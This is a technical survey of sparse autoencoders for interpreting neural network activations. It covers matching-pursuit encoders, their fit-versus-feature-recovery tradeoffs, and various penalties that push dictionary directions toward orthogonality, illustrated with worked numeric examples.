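Mallat and Zhang introduced matching pursuit in 1993 to write signals as short sums of directions from a large dictionary. Moussallam, Daudet and Richard (2011), in *Matching Pursuits with Random Sequential Subdictionaries*, give the standard form, which assumes directions of length 1:

1. Set the residual $r$ to the activation $x$ and every coefficient to zero.
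2. Find the direction $d_j$ with the largest absolute dot product $|d_j \cdot r|$.
3. Add $d_j \cdot r$ to the coefficient of $d_j$, and subtract $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the residual is small enough or the number of steps reaches a limit.

Orthogonal matching pursuit selects directions in the same way, but after each selection it refits the coefficients of all the chosen directions by least squares. This makes the residual perpendicular to every direction chosen so far.

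Take two overlapping directions and an activation that contains both:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

The dot products of $d_1$ and $d_2$ with $x$ are 2.6 and 2.2. If we use both as coefficients, we count the overlap between $d_1$ and $d_2$ twice, and the reconstruction is $(3.92, 1.76)$. Matching pursuit starts with $2.6\,d_1$, which leaves a residual of $(0, 0.8)$. The dot product of $d_2$ with this residual is only 0.64.

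| Method | Coefficient of $d_1$ | Coefficient of $d_2$ | Squared error | Dot product of final residual with $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projections | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.66 | −1.32 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Matching pursuit gives $d_1$ too large a coefficient because the 2.6 includes 0.6 that comes from $d_2$. Subtracting $0.64\,d_2$ then leaves a residual that is no longer perpendicular to $d_1$. A third step would choose $d_1$ again and lower its coefficient to 2.22, and further steps would bring the two coefficients closer to 2 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit reaches 2 and 1 in two steps.

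A trained encoder can also correct for overlap, because its encoder directions can differ from its decoder directions. In this example, the encoder directions $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ return exactly 2 and 1. When the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, no single matrix can correct exactly for every input, because the right correction depends on which latents are active. Biases and the nonlinearity help, but only partly.

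Both pursuit algorithms can select the wrong latents. Suppose we add $(0, 1)$ to the dictionary and encode $(1, 1)$, which contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in equal amounts. Both algorithms select $d_2$ first because its dot product with the input, 1.4, is the largest. Orthogonal matching pursuit then reconstructs the input perfectly as $1.25\,d_2 + 0.25\,d_1$, even though the input didn't contain $d_2$.

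### How an MP-SAE works

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues build the MP-SAE, an SAE whose encoder is matching pursuit. It uses the same dictionary to score the latents and to reconstruct the activation, so it has no separate encoder weights. They unroll the algorithm, treating each step as a layer of a network, so that gradient descent can train the dictionary through all the steps. If the encoder chooses a latent more than once, it adds that latent's coefficients together, so L0 can be lower than the number of steps.

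Each residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. If $d$ is that latent's direction and has length 1, then

$$d \cdot r_{\text{new}} = d \cdot r - (d \cdot r)(d \cdot d) = 0 .$$

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error falls by exactly the square of the new coefficient:

$$\|r_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - (d \cdot r)^2 .$$

In our example it goes from 7.40 to 0.64 to 0.23. An additional step can therefore never make the reconstruction worse.

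The proof applies only to the latest choice, so the chosen latents need not be perpendicular to each other. In our example, matching pursuit chose both $d_1$ and $d_2$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. But it is unlikely to choose near-duplicates one after another. If a candidate has cosine similarity $c$ with the latent just chosen, its dot product with the residual is at most $\sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\|r\|$, which is 31% of the residual's length at $c = 0.95$. Costa and colleagues also observed that residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices, although nothing guarantees this.

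These results depend on directions of length 1, which MP-SAEs don't always have. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, reports that the reference implementation doesn't enforce this length during training, and that the lengths fell below 1 in his sparser MP-SAEs. If the chosen direction has length 0.9, 19% of the residual's dot product with it remains after the step, so the new residual isn't quite perpendicular to that direction, though the error still falls. Chanin leaves open whether the shorter directions are a harmful shortcut or a sensible way to avoid fitting interference.

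Mallat and Zhang also proved that, with enough steps, matching pursuit reconstructs everything that the dictionary can express. Their proof uses absolute dot products, but *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a companion paper by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), gives an algorithm that chooses the largest signed dot product. In our example, this version gets stuck after two steps, because the dot products are then −0.38 and 0. This problem should be rare with thousands of latents, since one will nearly always have a positive dot product.

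Each step is a linear function of the residual, but the residual depends on the earlier choices, so the whole encoder is nonlinear. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that MP-SAEs may therefore capture some of what Engels and colleagues found in the nonlinear part of an SAE's residual. The evidence for this is indirect, mainly that MP-SAEs have a better fit.

### Conditional orthogonality and the concept tree

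MP-SAEs are meant for concepts that form a hierarchy. Earlier work by Park and others found that parent and child concepts tend to lie in perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level can overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this pattern conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$, the condition is

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

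This is looser than requiring all directions to be nearly perpendicular, because it allows any overlap within a level, but it is stricter between levels, where the overlap must be exactly zero. Each level then needs its own subspace, and the dimensions of these subspaces can't add up to more than the activation's dimension.

To test this, Costa and the others built a tree of 20 concepts in a 20-dimensional space. It has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Every input contains one parent and at most one of its children, for a true L0 of 1.36. They varied the cosine similarity between concepts at the same level and compared four SAEs:

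| Similarity within a level | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absorption: child latents include the parent | Avoids absorption in some runs, but gives siblings a negative overlap | Recovers everything |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some of the overlap recovered | Inconsistent, and misses the overlap | Recovers everything |
| 0.6 | Some of the overlap recovered | Misses the overlap | Keeps the hierarchy and some of the overlap |
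| 0.9 | Worse, with some overlap between children | Worse | Keeps the hierarchy, but uses only one child per parent |

The test suited MP-SAEs in two ways. First, it had no superposition, because there were as many dimensions as concepts. Second, the other SAEs had to meet an L0 target of 1.36, while the MP-SAE kept selecting latents until the residual's length was below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, which helps an SAE meet an L0 target but has no benefit when that number isn't limited.

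With a limit on the number of steps, matching pursuit could make absorption easier. Suppose parent and child have perpendicular directions $f_0$ and $f_1$, both are present with strength 1, and the dictionary contains $f_0$ and $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Their dot products with the input are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit chooses the combined latent. This leaves a residual of zero, so the parent latent automatically stays off. An ordinary encoder would have to learn weights that turn it off.

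### Fit and overlap in trained MP-SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also compares SAEs on the final-layer activations of four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT). The SAEs had 25 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and were trained on ImageNet photographs. At similar L0, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance than the other SAEs in all four models. Each setting had only one SAE, so we can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

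Costa and colleagues found the same advantage on the MNIST digits. With 10 active latents, the MP-SAE kept improving as they widened the dictionary, while the other designs levelled off. The latents it selected early tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. For an image of a zero with a stroke inside it, two latents were enough to show the overall shape.

To measure overlap, both papers use the Babel function. For a group of $r$ latents, it adds up their absolute cosine similarities with one latent outside the group, and reports the largest total that any such choice gives:

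$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\ \max_{j \notin S}\ \sum_{i \in S} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

For the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, $\mu_1(1) = 0.8$ and $\mu_1(2) = 1.4$. The Babel function measures the worst case, so it can show problems that don't show up in an average. In the earlier example, 100 of 32,768 latents shared a component of 0.5 along one feature, which barely changed the average similarity $c_{\text{dec}}$. At $r = 99$, those latents would have a Babel score of about 25, compared with roughly 7 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

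MP-SAE dictionaries had higher Babel scores than the other SAEs' dictionaries, so their directions overlapped more overall. But the latents chosen together for an input overlapped less than in the other SAEs. This held for the vision models, for MNIST and for a small language model trained on children's stories.

Some of this follows from the algorithm, which avoids latents similar to the one it has just chosen, so it isn't evidence that the latents are separate concepts. The same mechanism lets similar latents sit in the dictionary without interfering with each other, so training is less likely to remove them. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) warns that this kind of SAE may learn duplicates of a feature, especially a strong one, to fit noise. Because MP-SAEs can work with an overlapping dictionary, a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is also a less useful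 guide to their L0.

MP-SAEs also behaved differently from ordinary SAEs on models such as CLIP, which map images and captions into a shared space. *From Flat to Hierarchical* scores each latent by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. Most latents of ordinary SAEs scored near 0 or 1, so they responded almost entirely to one kind of input. Many MP-SAE latents scored in between. The paper proposes that early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, which leaves shared content for later steps. However, a latent that responds to zebras in images and to something unrelated in captions would also get an intermediate score.

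### Better fit with worse latents

The first detailed test on a larger language model was less favourable. Chanin trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using 300 million tokens, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0:

| MP-SAE | Stops when | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparser | The residual's length is below 50, a latent repeats, or it has taken 300 steps | About 85 |
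| Less sparse | The residual's length is below 30, a latent repeats, or it has taken 400 steps | About 265 |
| Fixed number of steps | It has taken 85 steps | 85 |

All three explained more variance than the ordinary SAEs, but they did clearly worse at sparse probing with either 1 or 16 latents. They also had much more absorption, the opposite of what the concept tree suggested. Chanin says the analysis isn't rigorous, and he advises against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work. One possible reason for the disagreement over absorption is a limit on steps, which makes it useful to represent an input with fewer latents.

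The probing result needs careful interpretation because probing uses only the latents' activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control SAE whose decoder directions are in the wrong order. Its reconstruction is wrong, but its activations, and hence its probing score, are the same as the intact SAE's. This is less of a concern for an MP-SAE, whose activations are computed from its decoder directions.

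Results on synthetic data agree with Chanin's. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAEs had the best fit of the five designs but recovered the true features poorly. They then varied the dimension of the activations from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features, so the features overlapped more at lower dimensions. As overlap increased, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance but their latents matched the true features less well, whereas the other designs explained less of the variance.

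Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs improve their fit by exploiting chance overlaps between directions. A rough calculation shows how this could work. Among 4,096 random directions, the number of latents in their SAEs, the one that best matches a given vector typically accounts for about 5% of the vector's squared length in 256 dimensions and less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. Matching pursuit can make such a gain at every step, whether or not the latent it chooses is a real feature. An encoder that scores all latents at once benefits less, because its choices may overlap and count the same content twice.

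The concept tree had no superposition, so it couldn't reveal this problem. *From Flat to Hierarchical* says that MP-SAE wasn't meant as a superior architecture. It adds that MP-SAE may be poorly suited to flat, entangled and categorical concepts, and that a greedy algorithm may be brittle when there is a lot of noise.

### The cost of repeated scoring

Each step of matching pursuit takes as much computation as the whole encoder of an ordinary SAE, and the steps have to run one after another. Chanin trained an ordinary SAE in about 2 hours on one H100 graphics processor. MP-SAEs took around a day, and could take more than 100 hours without a residual threshold and a cap on steps. The version with exactly 85 steps trained over three times faster than the other MP-SAE with the same L0, and fit slightly better.

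After training, we can avoid some of the computation by storing the dot products between all pairs of directions and using them to update the scores. For 32,768 latents, this means storing about a billion numbers.

Iterative hard thresholding is another way to improve the code for each input. It starts from a one-pass code, uses the residual to adjust all the coefficients together, keeps the $k$ largest and repeats. In our example with $k = 2$, the raw projections are 2.6 and 2.2. Adding half of each direction's dot product with the residual changes them to 1.94 and 1.42, and the squared error falls from 2.66 to 0.15. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) uses this method in an SAE and tests it with up to 32 iterations. The number of iterations doesn't depend on $k$, whereas matching pursuit needs at least $k$ steps to activate $k$ latents.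 Iterative hard thresholding can also drop a latent it selected earlier.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) avoids repeated scoring. Its MF-SAE first applies a learned linear map and offset to the activation, then scores all latents at once using the dictionary's own directions. This takes the same amount of compute as a TopK SAE of equal width. In our example, a map that sends $d_1$ to $(1, 0)$ and $d_2$ to $(0, 1)$ would make the raw projections exactly right. But when there are more directions than dimensions, no linear map can make them all perpendicular.

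Pursuit can also save time by replacing gradient descent as the way to build a dictionary. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from the language model's activations, adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs worst from the directions already chosen. This takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, and it made it possible to build dictionaries for Llama-3.1 405B on a single consumer GPU. The reconstructions are generally worse than an SAE's, though they are similar for some models.

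### Choosing when to stop

In pursuit, the stopping rule controls sparsity. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is much like choosing $k$ in a TopK SAE. A threshold on the residual instead sets how closely the reconstruction must match the input and lets L0 vary between inputs.

A threshold on the residual's length depends on the scale of the data, just as λ does. Moussallam and colleagues use the ratio of the reconstruction's squared length to the residual's, which doesn't depend on scale. In our example, this ratio is about 11 after one step of matching pursuit and 40 after two.

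Neither version identifies where the features end and the noise begins. The error keeps falling as long as some latent has a non-zero dot product with the residual, even if only noise remains. A strict threshold could therefore add latents that don't correspond to any feature, while a loose one could leave out weak features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the flexible stopping point as useful because the true sparsity of a network is unknown. This flexibility makes it easier to try several values, but the user still has to choose one.

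### Changing $k$ after training

We can run an MP-SAE for more or fewer steps than it was trained with, and its error never rises as we add steps, unlike a TopK SAE's. *From Flat to Hierarchical* shows this difference on the small story-trained model, with SAEs trained at an L0 of 100. As the number of latents used in the reconstruction increased, the TopK SAE's error fell until about 100 latents and then rose sharply, while the MP-SAE's error kept falling. A ReLU SAE's error levelled off because it had no more active latents to add.

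Raising $k$ after training can increase the reconstruction error because a TopK SAE trains only the $k$ latents it keeps for each input. If a latent usually ranks just below the cutoff on some kind of input, training does not make its value useful there. With the earlier activation $(3, 4)$, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ with raw projections raised the squared error from 0 to 16. Matching pursuit would have added nothing after its first choice, because the error was already 0.

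Lowering $k$ after training causes a different problem, because the remaining latents keep values that were right only in combination with the dropped ones. In this section's example, an encoder trained at $k = 2$ should return 2 for $d_1$ and 1 for $d_2$. Keeping only the larger value gives $2d_1$, with a squared error of 1. With $d_1$ alone, a value of 2.6 would be better, with a squared error of 0.64.

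Training with several values of $k$ makes a TopK SAE more flexible. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that Gao and colleagues had to train on a mixture of sparsity levels to get this behaviour. Their approach, Multi-TopK, adds up the errors at different values of $k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \in K} w_k\, \|x - \hat{x}_k\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the reconstruction from the $k$ largest latents and $w_k$ is a weight. All the reconstructions use the same latent values, so training has to compromise. For our single input, with equal weights on $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, the best values are about 2.37 and 0.78:

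| Method | Squared error with one latent | Squared error with two latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK trained at $k = 2$ | 1 | 0 |
| TopK trained at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0.64 | 0 |

Matching pursuit gives its first latent the value that works best when that latent is used alone, and changes that value only if it chooses the latent again. Its reconstruction with two latents is therefore worse than it could be. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by recalculating both values after it chooses the second latent.

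This flexibility doesn't always improve results. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) uses SAE latents in a text search system. It trains a Hierarchical TopK SAE, which learns at several sparsity levels, with $k = 32$ so that later fine-tuning can use a lower $k$. The search results were no better than with an ordinary TopK SAE.

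## Orthogonality between features and its cost in fit

Matching pursuit makes the residual perpendicular to the latent it has just chosen, but it lets the dictionary's directions overlap. Other methods penalize overlap in the training loss. The penalties differ because people use "orthogonal" for at least four properties of an SAE.

### Four meanings of orthogonality

Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $e_i$ its encoder direction, the weights it applies to the activation.

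- **Between decoder directions:** $d_i \cdot d_j = 0$. This depends only on the dictionary.
- **Between encoder and decoder:** $e_i \cdot d_j = 0$ for $i \neq j$, also known as bi-orthogonality. Adding some of $d_j$ to an activation then leaves latent $i$'s score unchanged.
- **Between activations over the data:** the values of latents $i$ and $j$ have zero correlation across inputs (decorrelation).
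- **Between a residual and the latents already chosen:** $r \cdot d_i = 0$. This concerns the code for one input, as in the pursuit algorithms.

An SAE can have any one of the first three properties without the other two, as these pairs from earlier examples show:

| Pair of latents | $d_1 \cdot d_2$ | $e_1 \cdot d_2$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$, with $e_1 = (1,-1)$, $e_2 = (0,1)$ | 0 | −1 | −0.11 |
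| $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, with $e_1 = (1,-0.75)$, $e_2 = (0,\ 1.25)$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (1,-2)/\sqrt5$, with encoders equal to decoders | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The top row uses the parent and child features from the absorption example. The middle row assumes two features with a correlation of 0.4, which the encoder recovers exactly. The bottom row uses the two non-perpendicular directions with uncorrelated scores from the sparse PCA example, without a ReLU.

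For hierarchical features, it matters whether the penalty applies to decoder overlap or to correlation between activations. In the absorption example, the correct latents have perpendicular decoder directions, but their activations have a correlation of 0.40 because the child never occurs without the parent. With absorption, the cosine similarity of the decoder directions rises to 0.71, while the correlation falls to −0.11. A penalty on decoder overlap therefore favors the correct latents, while a penalty on squared correlation favors absorption.

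### Why a wide dictionary must overlap

At most $m$ non-zero directions can be mutually perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, because such directions are linearly independent and an $m$-dimensional space has at most $m$ linearly independent directions. They are independent because if some combination $\sum_i c_i d_i$ is zero, taking its dot product with $d_j$ leaves only $c_j \|d_j\|^2 = 0$, and $c_j$ must be zero because $d_j$ is non-zero.

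The Welch bound, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use to study interventions on language models, gives the least overlap possible beyond that number. Put the dot products of $n$ directions of length 1 into a matrix $G = D^\top D$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$. This is also the sum of the squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

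$$\max_{i \neq j}\,(d_i \cdot d_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n - m}{m(n-1)} .$$

Among 32,768 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.0201 in absolute value. With 65,536 directions, this lower bound rises to 0.0205.

The bound also applies to the root-mean-square overlap, which is 0.0208 for random directions in this space. Training therefore can't make the typical overlap much smaller than in a random dictionary, but it can remove the large overlaps.

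Low overlap is attractive partly because it can make codes unique. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov: if the largest overlap is $\mu$, no activation has two different exact codes with $K$ or fewer active latents, as long as

$$K < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Even if a dictionary of 32,768 directions reached the Welch minimum, the theorem would guarantee unique codes only for up to 25 active latents. Codes with more active latents may still be unique.

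### Penalising the nearest neighbour

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, start from the observation that absorption and merged features both create overlap. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, a latent for "red square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The online post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* similarly argues that an L1 penalty may make latents represent common combinations of features. OrtSAE adds this term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

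$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\ j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $C(i)$ is a random group of latents that includes $i$. Comparing every pair of the 65,536 latents would take about two billion dot products, so each training step splits them into eight groups of 8,192 and compares latents only within each group. Two near-duplicates end up in the same group on about one step in eight. Squaring the similarity makes a value of 0.6 count 36 times as much as a value of 0.1.

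The penalty takes the maximum over signed cosine similarities, so it does not penalize negative overlap. It would do little to prevent the earlier example of a "French poetry" latent with a small negative "Harry Potter" component, because that latent's similarity to a "Harry Potter" latent is negative.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, with activations from layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Llama-3-8B. These are the results at layer 20 with an L0 of 70:

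| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Average similarity to nearest neighbour | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 |

The orthogonality penalty increased unexplained variance by about 4% in Gemma and 3% in Llama, whereas the Matryoshka SAEs increased it by 20% in both models. At layer 12, substituting OrtSAE's reconstructions changed the language model's predictions about as much as substituting BatchTopK's.

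A rough calculation shows why the loss of fit is so small. Reducing the similarity of two directions from 0.354 to 0.112 means turning each by about 7°. A latent that is 7° off its feature's direction misses only about 1.5% of the feature's squared length. The fit would therefore worsen little even if the original directions were correct, so a small loss of fit is weak evidence that the features are nearly perpendicular.

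The penalty treats all latents equally, whereas reconstruction error gives more weight to latents that are active often or strongly. We should therefore expect the penalty to distort rare latents most.

OrtSAE reduced absorption by more than half, but the Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption still, despite slightly more overlap between features, so overlap is not a reliable measure of absorption. In the Gemma Scope case described earlier, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about the same as typical nearest neighbours in OrtSAE. A penalty on similarity would barely affect such a pair.

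Some other evidence is less direct. At layer 20 of Gemma, a meta-SAE explained 34% of the variance in OrtSAE's decoder directions and 49% in BatchTopK's. In another test, 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.2, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's own latents. Random directions would do very well on both tests, since they have little structure to compress and their nearest neighbours in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.09.

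Tests of what the latents do gave mixed results. OrtSAE was better than BatchTopK but worse than Matryoshka at removing spurious correlations, such as the influence of gender on a profession classifier. All three had similar sparse probing and automated interpretability scores. Since OrtSAE directly reduces the overlap that $c_{\text{dec}}$ measures, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would be a poor guide to the right L0 for it.

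### Penalising every pair and testing interventions

Miller and colleagues penalize the dot products of all pairs:

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

Summing squared similarity over all pairs can rank dictionaries differently from OrtSAE's penalty. For example, four directions in a plane could lie at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, or they could be two perpendicular directions that each appear twice. The sum is 2 in both cases, the minimum for four directions of length 1 in a plane. OrtSAE's average squared similarity is 0.5 for the evenly spaced directions and 1 for the duplicates. So the sum over all pairs doesn't necessarily discourage duplicates, even though it includes them.

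We want to change one concept inside a language model without disturbing others. Adding $\delta\, d_j$ to an activation changes its projection on $d_k$ by $\delta\,(d_j \cdot d_k)$. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units along $d_j$ also adds 6 to the projection on $d_k$.

Moving an activation by $\delta$ along one latent's direction also changes its projections onto any latents that overlap with it. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output, and this bound grows with the average squared overlap. Their proof reads the latents by plain projection. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound then implies that the squared changes to all the other projections add up to at least 27$\delta^2$ on average. Most of these changes are tiny, and an encoder with thresholds can ignore many of them, so the orthogonality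 penalty is more likely to help in practice by removing a few large overlaps.

They first fine-tuned an existing TopK SAE of this size on maths problems at $k = 20$, applying the penalty to 1,024 random latents at each step. Then they froze its decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place.

An intervention test used 12 latents for male first names, replacing one name's latent with another's while the model solved maths problems. Across 3,960 cases, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. On Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties also led the model to use the new name more often, and the two strongest made it drop the old name more often.

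Other measures of interference were less consistent. The share of the original answer's words that reappeared in the same order after the intervention was 76.3% with no penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. The strongest penalty also left only about two thirds as many latents in use, so some of the improvement might come from having fewer competing latents. Interpretability scores didn't differ significantly.

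This is the most direct evidence that reducing overlap helps with interventions. It is weaker evidence about the original model's features or how much reducing overlap worsens the fit, because the language model could adapt to the new dictionary and compensate for reconstruction errors.

### Encoder–decoder orthogonality

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* penalizes overlap between each latent's encoder direction and the other latents' decoder directions. With $E$ as the encoder matrix and $D$ as the decoder matrix, the term is

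$$\lambda_1\,\frac{\|ED - \text{diag}(ED)\|_F}{n^2 - n}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The goal is for the SAE to be able to encode its own output without one latent affecting another's score. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ can satisfy this exactly with the right encoder, so the term doesn't require concepts to be perpendicular. But it can't reach zero for a useful dictionary with more directions than dimensions. If each $e_i \cdot d_i$ is 1, the Welch minimum applies to these overlaps too.

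The orthogonality term applies only to the top level of the hierarchical SAE, which was trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. In an ablation on SAEs trained on the model's output token vectors, the latents looked about as interpretable and hierarchical without the term. Examples were compared by eye, and no figure is given for the term's effect on fit. The final SAEs kept the term because it reduced the number of dead latents, which almost never activate.

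As printed, the term is extremely weak. With 16,384 latents, typical overlaps of 0.02 and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, it adds only about 0.0000001 to the loss for activations of length 1. The code may scale it differently, since a term this small would be unlikely to revive latents. Either way, the experiment doesn't show what strong bi-orthogonality would do.

### Penalising directions that are easy to rebuild

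A direction can be a mixture without being very close to any one of its parts. An equal sum of eight perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.35 with each. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, targets such mixtures by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE. If the meta-SAE reconstructs direction $d_i$ as $\hat d_i$, the main SAE's loss gains

$$\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

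Each latent's term is 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs its direction perfectly and falls as the error grows. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, a squared error of 0.5 reduces it to 0.61. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps learning the structure that remains in the directions.

Levinson tested nine settings on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, an L0 of 64 and 1,800 meta-latents. Three of them show the tradeoff:

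| $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2$ | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −3.5% | +1.8% |
| 0.3 | 1 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1 | 1 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

Co-occurrence here is the average absolute correlation between the on–off patterns of two latents. At the middle setting, using the SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. The average score on an automated interpretability test rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. In one case, separate latents for "excessively" and "also" replaced a latent for the word "too".

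The drop in co-occurrence is less convincing than the interpretability result. The ordinary SAE in this comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. Compared with those, the drop would be about 2%. Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee better latents, since absorption reduced the absolute correlation from 0.40 to 0.11 in the parent–child example.

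On layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the interpretability score by 8.6% and the reconstruction error by 8.2%. Levinson treats these results as preliminary because the SAEs hadn't finished training.

### Decorrelating the activations

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, penalizes correlation between activations directly. If $A$ contains the activations for a batch of inputs, the term is

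$$\lambda_{\text{tc}}\,\|\text{Corr}(A) - I\|_F^2 .$$

Another term keeps each unit's variance from collapsing to zero. The network has no decoder, so there is no reconstruction error to compare. It learned prototypes of digits, and a classifier trained on its outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE. Oursland says the small number of trials rules out strong claims.

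The paper also describes a separate penalty on overlap between the weight vectors, but its experiments don't include it. Keeping this penalty separate makes sense because two units with perpendicular weights can still respond to inputs that occur together. In language, many concepts imply others, so the correct activations will often be correlated, and forcing the correlations to zero would distort them.

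### Are a network's features orthogonal?

The case for near-orthogonality is strongest for unrelated concepts. Representing them in overlapping directions causes interference and has no obvious benefit beyond saving space. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models represent unrelated concepts almost perpendicularly. Lee and colleagues cite Till's argument that an SAE without near-orthogonal directions may fail to recover the true features, because a dense activation has infinitely many decompositions.

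That argument depends on the true features being nearly orthogonal. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the five features in a pentagon have cosine similarities of 0.31 with their neighbours and −0.81 with the others. An SAE that recovered them correctly would have to reproduce those overlaps. Similarly, if a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, adjacent days have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

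Sibling concepts raise the same problem. In Park and colleagues' theory, on which the hierarchical SAE is based, the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Suppose the distinguishing vectors for three breeds lie at 120° to each other in a plane perpendicular to "dog", and that these vectors and "dog" all have length 1. The complete vectors for any two breeds then have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and their distinguishing vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so neither set is orthogonal. This is compatible with the conditional orthogonality in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which allows overlap within a level of the hierarchy.

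Making latents orthogonal when the features they represent are not worsens either fit or sparsity. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Making their latents perpendicular means turning each latent about 18° away from its feature. Reconstructing a feature with only its own latent then leaves 10% of the feature's squared length unexplained. Using both latents removes this error, but then representing one feature requires two active latents.

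Levinson's results fit this concern. At $\lambda_2 = 1$, reconstruction became much worse and co-occurrence increased, which Levinson attributes to forcing apart directions that share real structure. Optimisation problems could have the same effect, so the results don't prove that the features overlap.

Whether features are orthogonal also depends on how we measure angles. In the hierarchical SAE's experiments on output token vectors, meaningful latents appeared only after rescaling the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction. Rescaling changes angles, so concepts that overlap in the original space may be perpendicular in the new one.

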